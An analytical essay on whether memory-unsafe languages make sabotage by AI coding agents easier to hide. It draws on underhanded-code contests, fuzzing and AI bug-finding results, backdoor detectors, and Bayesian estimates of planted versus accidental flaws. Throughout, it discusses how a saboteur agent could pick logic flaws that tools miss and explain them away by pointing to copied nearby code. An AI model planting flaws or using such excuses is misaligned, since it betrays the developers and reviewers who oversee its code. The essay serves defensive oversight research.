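### Permissive syntax and unsafe memory

C's reputation for being easy to abuse rests on two separate features of the language, its syntax and its treatment of memory. A common beginner's mistake involves only the syntax. Suppose a programmer wants to lock an account on the third failed login:

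```c
if (attempts = 3) {
    lock_account();
}
```

A single `=` stores a value. The code therefore sets `attempts` to 3, treats the result as true and locks the account every time. The fix is to compare the two values:

```c
if (attempts == 3) {
    lock_account();
}
```

The faulty version uses memory correctly, so a sanitizer does not flag it. C accepts it because any number can stand for true or false. Java and Rust reject the same line at compile time, and C compilers can warn about it. The same one-character difference was used outside contests in a 2003 attempt to subvert the Linux kernel.

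Only 5 of Wheeler's 40 samples needed unsafe memory access in the strict sense. A broader count would add at least two more, one that used a value before setting it and one that depended on an order of evaluation that C leaves open. Even so, at least four-fifths of the entries the judges scored in Horn's contest did not depend on reading or writing in the wrong place. Many exploited C's permissive syntax, above all its macros, or relied on readers misreading the text. Bounds checks would have stopped the five overflows but not the tricks that used macros, look-alike characters or disguised comments. Horn's contest therefore mainly supports the claim that C is easy to abuse, which is different from the claim that memory unsafety is easy to abuse.

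A team choosing between C and Java may not care about the difference, because Java also lacks C's macros and rejects most confusions of `=` and `==`. Formatting habits matter too. Wheeler cites a 2013 survey in which 70% of Go code already had the layout produced by the language's standard formatter, which leaves little room for misleading indentation. These advantages are unrelated to memory, but they affect how the evidence bears on the second premise. Some of the danger that seems to come from unsafe memory may come from C's old, lenient syntax, and stricter rules and compiler settings can reduce that danger without a change of language.

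Some of the tricks would also work in a memory-safe language. A reader can mistake one character for another in Rust as easily as in C, unless the project's tools reject confusing names.

### The best entries

The count of 5 in 40 describes a typical entry, but a saboteur would use the best flaw available. Memory errors were much more common among the best entries than among the rest.

Horn scored entries out of ten for a combination of creativity, believability and accuracy of the count. The scores in Wheeler's appendix average 6.5 for the five out-of-bounds samples and 4.5 for the other 35. All five were in the top twelve, and one won its category. A program that used a macro won the other category. The gap in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the five adapted another entrant's program and because a creative flaw isn't necessarily well hidden. Wheeler's verdicts on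 whether samples looked suspicious are more relevant to human review. Four of the five out-of-bounds samples (80%) looked innocent to him, as did 21 of the other 35 (60%). If one of those four had looked suspicious to him, the two rates would have been equal.

Memory misuse was more common among Craver's winners, appearing in seven of the nine winning entries across the eight contests. Four overwrote data they should not have touched. The other three used uninitialised memory, misused a pointer or read data as the wrong type, all of which safe Rust and Java also rule out. One of the joint winners in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2005 challenge* (2005) earned praise for a flaw that automatic source analysis could not easily flag. In 2013 a runner-up relied on undefined behaviour, and an optimising compiler removed a check that was visible in the source. Reading the source more carefully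 does little to catch such a flaw unless the reader also knows what compilers may do with the code.

The two exceptions, though, relied on flaws that a programmer could also write in Java or Go. The winner of the Underhanded C Contest (2006) made what Craver calls a very common coding mistake, a loop that repeated the same work too often. The Underhanded C Contest (2008) drew over 100 entries, more than any before it. The winner was a 55-line program with a logic flaw, and a buffer overflow came second. Craver held up the winning program as a model of the contest's philosophy because the code was simple, innocent, obvious and wrong.

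The winners are the contests' best evidence for the second premise, but Craver's preferences weaken that evidence. He wrote of the second-placed entry in 2008 that a buffer overrun "is always worthy of mention". He also chose a language and attracted contestants with memory tricks in mind. Because he hasn't published all the entries, outsiders can't tell whether memory errors were more likely to win than other flaws or whether contestants just submitted more of them.

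Craver's published accounts of the other entries are mixed. Most of the 2009 runners-up mishandled text input or used visually misleading code, and one contained a database injection flaw, a common problem in web applications in every language. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 submissions, all of high quality. About a third of them exploited a quirk of floating-point arithmetic that Java and Rust share.

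### Contests for other languages

Other organisers have run contests for languages that don't let a programmer corrupt memory directly. Wheeler's survey covers a 2015 JavaScript contest that received 34 valid entries, many of which relied on encoded data or misleading comments. He also tested some underhanded Python that would mainly mislead people who know other programming languages. When he opened it in an editor with syntax colouring, he missed the slight colour difference that gave it away. In 2005, the programmer Joe Walker argued that Java prevents many of the tricks used in the C contest, but he also discussed ways to write underhanded code in Java.

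Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on blockchains such as Ethereum. Its first underhanded contest, in 2017, was unusually useful because the language's developers studied the entries and changed the language and its compiler in response. Many entries reused the name of something built into the language, so a familiar name no longer meant what a reviewer would expect. The developers had added compiler warnings about this shortly before the contest, and they learned from the entries that the warnings were incomplete. Other entries sent money to a contract in a way that bypassed its internal accounting. Christian Reitwiessner, one of the developers, said that problem was hard to solve by changing the language. The team also found that some of the attacks could be detected by an automated solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical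 conditions can all hold at once.

Solidity's developers thus treated successful deception as a fault in the language, and they could fix part of that fault. Wheeler recommends the same approach for other languages.

The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, focused on encryption software. Many winners exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography, and Wheeler concludes that only specialists can review such code properly. One of the two tasks in the round whose results were presented at the DEF CON 23 security conference was to make GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, leak a secret key. GnuPG is written in C, so contestants could have planted a memory error, but the winner used a cryptographic flaw. This single case is only suggestive, because just three people or teams submitted a GnuPG patch and leaking a key lends itself to cryptographic tricks. It does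 show that a specialized cryptographic flaw can win even when memory errors are an option.

So people can write code that deceives a reader without any memory error. The contests can't show whether this is harder than deceiving a reader in C. No organiser gave contestants the same task in two languages and had the same judges look for the flaws, and contests publish their successful entries but not the number of failed attempts. For human readers, the winning C entries give the second premise some support, but nobody has measured the difference it asserts.

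The Underhanded Rust Contest could have helped to fill that gap. Its organisers announced it in December 2016 and extended the deadline to the end of March 2017, but they never posted a winner or even a sample, and Wheeler describes it as the only contest without any entrants. This does not show that nobody could hide a flaw in Rust. Too few people may have known the language well enough to enter, since its first stable version had appeared only in May 2015. It is also possible that few people heard about the contest or that the organisers lost interest. Contest results can also arrive years late. Craver's 2009 C contest closed in March 2010, and he did not announce the results until April 2013.

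A contest that gets no entries is informative only if that result is much more likely when underhanded Rust is hard to write than when it is easy. Suppose a new contest for a young language had a 60% chance of getting no entries if underhanded Rust were easy to write, and an 80% chance if it were hard. Starting from even odds that it is hard, seeing no entries would raise the odds to 4 to 3. Thirty entries from experienced Rust programmers, with a record of which flaws the judges found unaided, would be much stronger evidence either way.

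## How well tools and AI reviewers find memory errors

The contests tested people reading source code. Many C and C++ projects also rely on automated tools, and during 2026 AI models became good enough at finding flaws to be used alongside them. Memory errors have a serious drawback for a saboteur facing these methods, because a tool can prove that a memory error exists by running the program, which isn't possible for most logic flaws.

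### From a suspected error to a reproducible crash

A sanitizer recognises a memory error when it happens, but it can't make one happen. For that, developers use a fuzzer. Take the C program that stores a surname of any length in a 20-byte buffer:

1. A developer writes a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test. Here the inputs are names. For an image library, they would be image files.
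2. The developer builds the program with a sanitizer. AddressSanitizer adds checks to memory accesses and surrounds each buffer with a zone that the program must not touch.
3. The fuzzer takes a few sample inputs, such as "Lee", and changes them at random.
4. It tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. An input that reaches something new becomes a starting point for further changes.
5. Eventually the fuzzer tries a name of 20 characters or more. The program writes into the forbidden zone, and the sanitizer stops it and reports the bad access. The fuzzer saves the name.
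6. The developer runs the program on the saved name and gets the same crash. After adding the missing limit, they run it again to check that the crash has gone.

At no point does anybody have to judge whether the code looks wrong.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service offers this kind of testing free to open-source projects. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. Some projects also fuzz each proposed change, usually for about ten minutes.

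Fuzzing works in memory-safe languages too. An out-of-range index makes a Rust program panic, so a fuzzer can detect the error without a sanitizer. Shirai and Nourry (2026) compared languages and found that continuous fuzzing detected bugs more often in C++ and Rust, while bugs in Python took longer to detect. The higher frequency could mean that fuzzing works better in C++ and Rust, or that those projects had more bugs that fuzzing can find.

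An AI model can replace much of the random search by reading the code for missing checks and writing inputs meant to trigger errors. The sanitizer is still needed to confirm the errors, because models often report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to AddressSanitizer, which the paper says perfectly separates real memory errors from invented ones. Confirming reported bugs doesn't show how many the model misses.

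### Flaws that need a specification

Suppose a web shop should show customers only their own invoices, and a programmer writes this in Python:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return invoices[invoice_id]
```

The function never checks who is asking. The fix is to compare the user with the invoice's owner:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = invoices[invoice_id]
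    if invoice.owner != user:
        raise PermissionError("not your invoice")
    return invoice
```

A fuzzer could run the faulty version a million times without detecting anything unusual. The same code would be correct if the function served public notices. Developers can write a test for the rule about who may read what, but they have to do this for every rule in every program, whereas a sanitizer already checks for writes past the end of a buffer.

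Carlini and colleagues say automated searches for logic flaws have historically been much harder for the same reason, because the program never does anything that is easy to identify as forbidden. This also deprives the researchers of their near-perfect way of confirming what a model reports. They found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could often infer from the code the rule it was meant to enforce. For example, the model inferred that a login function exists to admit only authorised users, and it found several ways to bypass such logins completely. The researchers give no false-positive rate for the logic flaws it reported.

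Some logic flaws, such as command injection and path traversal, break a general rule that a tool can know in advance. In path traversal, an outsider makes a program open a file outside the folder it is supposed to use. A tool can watch the few functions that open files or run commands and raise an alarm when outside data reaches them in a dangerous form. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes Gondar, a system built around such functions. An early version found seven planted flaws in a competition: four path traversals, two command injections and one other injection.

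### Planted flaws in C and Java

That competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams searched real open-source projects for 63 flaws without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same flaws for up to six hours per harness. Comparing the results shows how much the AI added.

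| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the final | 40 | 23 |
| Fuzzing alone could find | 30 (75%) | 4 (17%) |
| AI systems found in addition | 8 | 14 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 |

Fuzzing did far better in C, as one would expect if memory errors are easier for it to find. But language is only a rough proxy for the kind of flaw, and other differences also favoured C. The Java programs needed more elaborate inputs and came with poorer samples to start from. Some of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers are poorly suited to finding such flaws. The organisers had also made most of the flaws in three C projects easy to find, to test how well the systems repaired them. Those projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws. Even if fuzzing found all 21, it must have found at least 9 of the other 19 (47%), so a gap between C and Java remains, but it is much smaller.

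The AI systems found similar proportions of the C flaws that fuzzing missed (8 of 10) and the Java flaws (14 of 19). This suggests that AI review is reducing the advantage that tools have had with memory errors. These totals combine all the teams' results, though, and no single system found more than 16 of the 22 flaws found. Teams also had to provide an input that made the program visibly misbehave, so the results are little evidence of how well AI systems find flaws like the missing invoice check.

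Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. Reviewers also receive a coding agent's work as a series of changes, so this result is more relevant to sabotage than one from searching a whole project.

### Separating review from confirmation

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVELIO*, built a system for C and C++ that makes full use of sanitizers. Revelio first has a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read every source file and list possible memory errors. A simple static analysis helps by flagging function inputs that the code doesn't seem to check. False positives do little harm at this stage, so the model can list even doubtful ones. Revelio then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining candidates by severity, confidence and whether a harness can reach the code.

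A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works on the most promising suspected flaws. For each one, it writes an input, runs the program with a sanitizer, and tries again if the sanitizer detects no error. After an apparent success, Revelio reruns the input from scratch and reports a flaw only if the sanitizer detects the error again.

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, took roughly an hour per project and cost about $300 in total. Maintainers fixed ten of the vulnerabilities within about two weeks. By a standard severity score, two were critical, five high and twelve moderate, but Hou and colleagues think about half are likely to be low severity.

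One of the critical flaws had been in OpenEXR, a widely used image library, for ten years. The code read two bytes from an entry in a table of text without checking that the entry was long enough. The mistake was simple, but an input had to pass several earlier checks to trigger it, and random changes rarely produce such an input. A static analyser could have flagged the line, but large C projects contain many similar lines that are harmless.

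None of the 19 reports was a false positive, largely because the design required a sanitizer to confirm each one. Revelio also found 16 reads through a null pointer. These were real errors, but Hou and colleagues reported them as ordinary bugs because they rarely affect security.

To measure what Revelio misses, they tested it on 100 projects with one known memory-safety flaw each, alongside three general-purpose coding agents.

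| System | Models | Known flaws found | All flaws found | Invalid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 175 | 0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 (partly 4.6) | 53% | 55 | 49% |
| Codex | GPT 5.5 | 39% | 39 | 60% |
| Sorcar | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 31 | 28% |

All four systems were told which file contained the known flaw, so the figures don't show how well the systems would search a whole project. The last column also includes reports whose test input failed to reproduce the error, and some of those reports may have described real flaws.

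Revelio beat agents that used more powerful models, so its procedure seems to matter a great deal. A smaller test that used only Sonnet 4.6 supports this. The model found 60% of known flaws whether or not the prompt described the two stages, and between 22% and 31% of its reports were invalid. When software enforced the stages, the model found 80% and none of its reports was invalid.

The procedure relies on a sanitizer for the final decision. Revelio discards suspected logic flaws early, and Hou and colleagues say business-logic flaws are harder to detect because no reliable sanitizer exists for them.

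### Old flaws in well-tested software

The strongest results of 2026 come from larger searches with more capable models. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's network code checked the end of a range of data but not the start, which let a remote attacker crash the machine. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

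The same model found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. Researchers have even written papers about how to fuzz it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn this error into a working attack. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high in severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. About 345 of the 423 came from AI-driven searches, and fewer than 40 from Mozilla's own fuzzing and other established methods.

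Mozilla had tried AI audits before, with older models that only read the code, but decided against running them at scale because of false positives. The newer models write and run test cases, which filter out most of the mistaken reports. However, Mozilla cautiously gives a "high" rating to any bug that AddressSanitizer reports as a use after free or an out-of-bounds access, without checking whether an attacker could exploit it.

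Some of the bugs Mozilla describes weren't simple memory errors. One was a gap in the logic that checks data leaving a sandbox, and finding another required the model to work out which inputs a privileged part of the browser should trust. So a model that can run a program may also find logic flaws in it, but Mozilla doesn't say how many of the 271 bugs were memory errors and how many were logic flaws.

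Linux developers have seen a similar change. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the kernel's security list, wrote in a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. Most had recently been worthless AI output, but by March 2026 most were correct. Different people had also begun to report the same bug independently, which almost never happened before. Frequent duplicates suggest that the tools can find only a limited number of the existing bugs and are gradually finding them all. A saboteur who plants a bug that these tools can find can't count on it staying hidden for long.

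### What human reviewers missed

All these old flaws had survived years of human review, but nobody has counted the memory errors that reviewers caught over the same years, so we can't tell how often reviewers miss them. We also can't conclude that people are worse at finding memory errors than logic flaws. Old logic flaws may be just as common, but they are harder to count because no tool can confirm them.

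SecurityWeek reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. If so, humans could have understood the memory errors in Firefox, but the project lacked enough expert time to look everywhere. AI models are a cheap substitute for that time. They would be for logic flaws too, except that a person may still have to decide whether each report is right.

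People can catch logic errors that automated checks accept, as Zhang and colleagues found when they examined repairs by AI agents. They gave Claude Code and a simpler agent the flaws from the DARPA final, with an input that triggered each, and asked for fixes. Claude Code produced 53 fixes that stopped the crash and passed every automated test, and the other agent produced 57. Security experts read these fixes and found that 20 of Claude Code's and 26 of the other agent's were still wrong. Some only hid the symptom, and others changed what the program did. The experts knew what each fix was for and had time to study it, advantages that reviewers of routine changes often lack.

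Older tools also miss many flaws, even memory errors. Hou and colleagues cite one study in which static analysers missed 47% to 80% of known vulnerabilities in C code, depending on the test, and another in which the best of 13 fuzzers found only a third of the flaws in a benchmark.

### Code the tools don't reach

A sanitizer checks only the code that runs, so a project's protection depends on how much of its code the fuzzer reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, which opens media files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

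A project's dependencies may go untested. The Linux document viewer Evince uses the DjVuLibre library, which OSS-Fuzz did not include, and the GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. Some projects also stay enrolled in OSS-Fuzz after their build breaks, so their developers wrongly believe the code is still being tested.

High coverage isn't enough either. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without finding a division by zero, because only one input value causes it. Fuzzers also have trouble with errors that need very large inputs or long running times. GitHub recommends static analysis and manual review for such cases.

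AI systems can write inputs that random changes would almost never produce, but they still need a program that builds and runs. In the DARPA final, several of these systems missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find. The test programs for Wireshark, a network analysis tool, took up about a terabyte and filled the systems' disks. Another flaw required a sanitizer other than AddressSanitizer. Several teams had included the right one, but only one team handled the flaw correctly.

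### Searching for backdoors

Most of these results concern accidental errors. A saboteur can choose a flaw that tools are likely to miss, so Revelio's 69% probably overstates the share of planted memory errors it would catch. The flaws in the DARPA final were planted, but the organisers wanted to measure the systems and had no reason to make every flaw as deceptive as possible.

Ordinary fuzzing is a poor test for backdoors that involve no memory error, such as a secret password that grants access, because using them doesn't crash the program. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore built Lily, which compares a program's behaviour before and after a change, in effect using the old version as a specification. It raises an alarm when a fuzzer's input makes the new version do something that is unusual for it and that the old version did not do with the same input.

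Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source projects with ten minutes of fuzzing per trial. It detected 90% of the backdoors in individual changes and 83% of those in full releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. These results are strong, but the test included only 13 changes with backdoors, some of them artificial. All the backdoors gave access to someone who knew a secret trigger, so they differ from a subtle flaw that looks like an honest mistake. The researchers also accept that a determined attacker might evade Lily, though this would take considerable effort and might fail.

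AI models did worse when they had to judge on their own what counted as a backdoor. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added backdoors to open-source servers and gave models only the compiled programs (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026). The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, even though a skilled person could have spotted the backdoors relatively easily. In one task it found the right function but judged the code legitimate. Across the models, 28% of the checks on clean programs produced a false alarm.

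Quesma's updated ranking, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows progress mainly on false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also solved 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 46% at its highest effort setting and raised no false alarms. The best scores come from models released by early 2026, so stronger models may now do better. Reviewers of a coding agent's work also have the source code, which should make the task easier.

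False alarms matter so much because sabotage is presumably rare. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor. A reviewer with a 28% false-alarm rate would raise about 280 false alarms across those programs and have a 49% chance of catching the backdoor. If one code change in 1,000 contained a backdoor and Lily performed as it did in its test, it would raise about two false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the backdoor. The two tests differ too much to compare the methods directly, but the calculation shows why a dependable check is more useful than a slightly more capable reviewer.

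### Which teams have the advantage

A team with good harnesses, sanitizers and a capable AI model can now detect memory errors more easily than most logic flaws. The second premise is therefore probably false for such a team, at least where its tools can run the code. A saboteur working in C can still choose a logic flaw, so the language doesn't make sabotage harder. It adds memory errors as an option, but they are often a worse choice for the saboteur than the flaws available in Java or Rust.

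The cost of the AI is falling quickly. Each finalist in the DARPA challenge had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models, while Revelio's searches cost a median of $42 per project less than a year later. Setting up the tools remains a bigger obstacle. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven finalists' systems, although public, were largely unusable outside the teams that built them. After adapting the winning system to run elsewhere, the researchers found ten new bugs in eight projects. People also have to deal with the results. At Mozilla, over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

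Teams that can't use leading models may get much less from AI review. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three small models that run on a local server. The models took 10 to 12 hours to scan 224 files, and a substantial proportion of their warnings were false. They had no sanitizer to check their warnings, so the poor results are due to the procedure as well as the models.

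If nobody fuzzes a C project, reviewers have only the source code to go on, and memory errors will probably remain harder to notice than other flaws. Teams with such projects would gain the most from a memory-safe language, because its checks are on by default and need no fuzzing harness.

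## Telling sabotage from an honest mistake

Finding a flaw does not show whether the agent planted it. A sanitizer reports planted and accidental overflows in the same way, and the same fix removes both. After an honest mistake, the team can correct the line and carry on, but after sabotage it has to distrust everything else the agent wrote. The third premise is that a memory-unsafe language makes sabotage easier to pass off as a mistake.

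### The odds that a flaw was deliberate

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how much a flaw should change a team's suspicions:

odds of sabotage after finding the flaw = odds before × (how often saboteurs produce such a flaw ÷ how often honest authors do)

In a hypothetical example, one change in 10,000 is sabotage, and sabotage always contains a certain flaw. Before anyone inspects a change, the odds that it is sabotage are 1 to 9,999.

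- If honest authors leave the flaw in 2% of changes, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. The odds rise to about 50 to 9,999, which is a 0.5% chance that the flaw was deliberate.
- If honest authors leave it in 0.02% of changes, the ratio is 5,000. The odds rise to about 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

If one of 10,000 changes contains a planted flaw and 2% of the rest contain the same kind of flaw by accident, a team that investigated every such flaw would look into about 200 honest mistakes to catch one saboteur. If the accidental rate were 0.02%, it would look into about two.

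The two chances depend heavily on how often coding agents commit sabotage, which nobody knows. If one change in 100 were sabotage, they would be 34% and 98%. But comparing languages doesn't require knowing that rate, because a flaw that honest authors make 100 times as often is 100 times weaker as evidence of sabotage.

An agent's record over many changes has the same problem. An honest agent that introduces flaws in 2% of its changes leaves about 20 in 1,000 changes, and chance alone can easily move that number by four or five, so one planted flaw would not stand out. If the rate were 0.02%, an honest agent would have only an 18% chance of leaving any flaw in 1,000 changes.

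The result also depends on how narrowly one describes the flaw. Suppose honest authors leave a memory error in 2% of changes, but only one in 100 of those errors would let an attacker take control. They then leave an error of that serious kind in 0.02% of changes. If a saboteur always plants the serious kind, finding one implies a 33% chance of sabotage, even though memory errors in general are common. This somewhat weakens the third premise. Because many memory errors only crash a program, they may make up a smaller share of the honest flaws an attacker could use than of honest flaws overall.

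### Logic flaws as an alternative excuse

A saboteur working in Rust would be unwise to rely on a memory error, because it would attract attention. Even on cautious assumptions, the Android data show that such errors are less than a thirtieth as common in Rust as in C and C++. But the saboteur could skip a permission check instead, and there the safer language makes no difference. If honest authors forget those checks in 2% of changes, the chance that a missing one is sabotage is again 0.5%.

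C allows the same logic flaws as Rust, so a saboteur working in C has every excuse it would have in Rust. C also allows memory errors, but this extra option may not help the saboteur much. Suppose one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, and honest authors leave memory errors in 2% of changes and logic flaws in another 2%. If saboteurs could use only logic flaws, such a flaw would be 50 times as likely in a sabotaged change as in an honest one, and finding one would put the chance of sabotage at about 0.5%. If saboteurs in C used each kind half the time, either kind would be 25 times as likely (0.5 ÷ 0.02), and the chance would be about 0.25%. That difference would hardly change what an investigator does.

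Using C would make sabotage much easier to pass off as an honest mistake only if honest authors made memory errors far more often than they made any logic flaw useful to a saboteur. For a coding agent, the honest authors to compare against are other coding agents.

### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

The most detailed evidence on honest agents in C and C++ comes from a November 2026 study by Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich. Their agents filled gaps in two versions of each project, one with secure code nearby and one with insecure code. The tasks came from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory vulnerabilities in real projects, each with the old code, the fix and an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers kept the cases where the fix changed a single function and the project contained similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and chose 20, from projects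 including FFmpeg and the document renderer Ghostscript.

The instructions described what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. An agent had 30 minutes to write it and could build and run code. Five agents each attempted both versions of every task five times. A solution counted as secure if the project built and the known input no longer triggered the flaw.

All five agents wrote fewer secure solutions when nearby code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling the most, from 91% to 42%. In one task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file that did a similar job and included a data-length check only when that file had one. When the check was missing, the test input exposed the flaw.

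An honest agent can leave a flaw at very different rates on the same task, depending on the surrounding code. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts beside secure code and 58% beside insecure code. Some failures may have been projects that didn't build, so these figures are upper limits on how often it left the flaw. If a saboteur always left the flaw, finding it would multiply the odds of sabotage by at least 11 beside secure code, but perhaps by only 1.7 beside insecure code. An investigator therefore needs to read the surrounding code before deciding how suspicious a flaw is.

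However, flaws in the surrounding code help explain a new flaw as an honest mistake only if they are of the right kind. In the companion experiment on web applications, agents mostly reproduced flaws of the same class as those nearby, and flaws that could not apply to the task had small and inconsistent effects. A missing length check is therefore more plausible as an honest mistake when the next file also lacks one than when the project is just careless in general.

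Copying also weakens the evidence from several flaws together. Two independent flaws, each with an honest rate of 2%, would multiply the odds of sabotage by 50 × 50, or 2,500. If an honest agent would have copied both from the same bad example, the second adds almost no evidence. Sun and colleagues point out that an adversary could have written the first flawed version, which honest agents then repeat. Investigators who clear the agent may therefore still have to find out who wrote the code it copied.

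Instructions also change how often honest agents introduce flaws. Telling agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap between results beside secure code and beside insecure code to 39–55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or asking for good security practice, reduced it to 11–32 points. When asked for good practice, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task securely beside secure code, but only 68% beside insecure code. No failures in 100 attempts would normally suggest a true rate below about 3%, although repeated attempts at 20 tasks are weaker evidence than 100 separate tasks. A flaw in those conditions would multiply the odds of sabotage by more than 30. Reminding honest agents about security makes the remaining flaws more suspicious, provided the reminder doesn't also lead saboteurs to introduce fewer flaws.

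These percentages don't apply to ordinary changes, because most changes to a C project couldn't introduce a memory error like the ones in these tasks. The projects are public, so agents may have seen the original flawed code in training. GLM 5.3, the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its attempts. An honest agent might therefore reproduce an old flaw from memory, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, because the missing code was the same in both.

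### The web experiment is not a comparison of languages

The web experiment had 96 tasks, covering 24 applications in each of Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. Agents wrote a new application in a project that already contained others. Compared with having no existing applications, secure ones raised the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 4.4 percentage points and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4, a gap of 7.8 points.

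On this like-for-like measure, the C and C++ gap is about 4.5 times as large, not ten times. The choice of agents can't explain most of this difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in both experiments and its gap was 12.5 points in one and 49 in the other.

The tasks differed too much to attribute the rest of the difference to the language. An agent writing missing code in FFmpeg has to work with the code around it, but the neighbouring web applications were separate programs that the agent could ignore. Sun and colleagues think this is why the effect was stronger in C and C++. The web tests also covered different flaws, such as command injection, badly stored passwords and missing permission checks. A web application had to pass every functional and security test, while a C solution only had to build and withstand one known input.

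Even a clean comparison of these gaps would not settle the third premise, because the gap measures how strongly nearby code influences an agent, not how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that left a permission check out of 90% of its web applications, regardless of the nearby code, would have a gap of zero, yet a deliberate omission would be very hard to distinguish from its usual mistakes.

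### What an agent's explanation is worth

Investigators who suspect a person of sabotage can ask why they wrote the code that way. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents the same question about their flawed C and C++ solutions, and the agents pointed to existing code in 76.5% of cases. The 69.9% recognition rate comes from separate copies of the same conversations, in which the researchers asked for a review instead.

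Without prompting, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its flawed solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three agents never did.

In most of these honest agents' flawed solutions, the agent could recognise the flaw when asked but hadn't mentioned it, so this behaviour is weak evidence of sabotage. Even if saboteurs always recognised their own flaws when asked, recognition would multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.699). Silence is even weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by at most about 1.1. An agent that recognises a flaw when asked may also not have known about it while writing the code, since the question makes it look again. The researchers asked only about flawed solutions, so they can't say how often agents would report flaws in correct code, but they didn't count vague warnings, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

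An agent's explanation is no better a guide. A saboteur could say that it followed existing code, and a reviewer who checked would find that code. This would make the explanation plausible without showing that it was true. If every saboteur and 76.5% of honest agents gave this explanation, hearing it would raise the odds of sabotage by a factor of 1.3, so it should not reassure the reviewer.

Rerunning the task is more informative. This is hard to do with a human programmer, who would remember the first attempt, but an investigator could restore the project to its earlier state, give a trusted agent the same instructions many times and count how often the flaw appears. If it appears in half the runs, its presence in the suspect's code is only weak evidence of sabotage. If it never appears in 100 runs, an honest agent would probably introduce it in less than 3% of attempts at that exact task.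 The investigator could also repair the nearby code and see whether the flaw becomes rarer, as Sun and colleagues did. Rerunning the suspect agent is less useful, because a saboteur may repeat the sabotage and a backdoored agent may behave well without its cue.

### How AI and human errors differ in C++

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes that people and AI models make in code, which matters because investigators might judge an agent by the mistakes people make. The study used 8,918 C++ programs that solved 851 programming-contest problems. People wrote 1,695 of them, and the other 7,223 came from Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, three older open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

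The researchers ran the programs on test inputs with AddressSanitizer and a second sanitizer that detects other undefined behaviour. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed and how hard each problem was, the odds of an error were 2.15 times as high for AI code, with a 95% range of 1.52 to 3.03.

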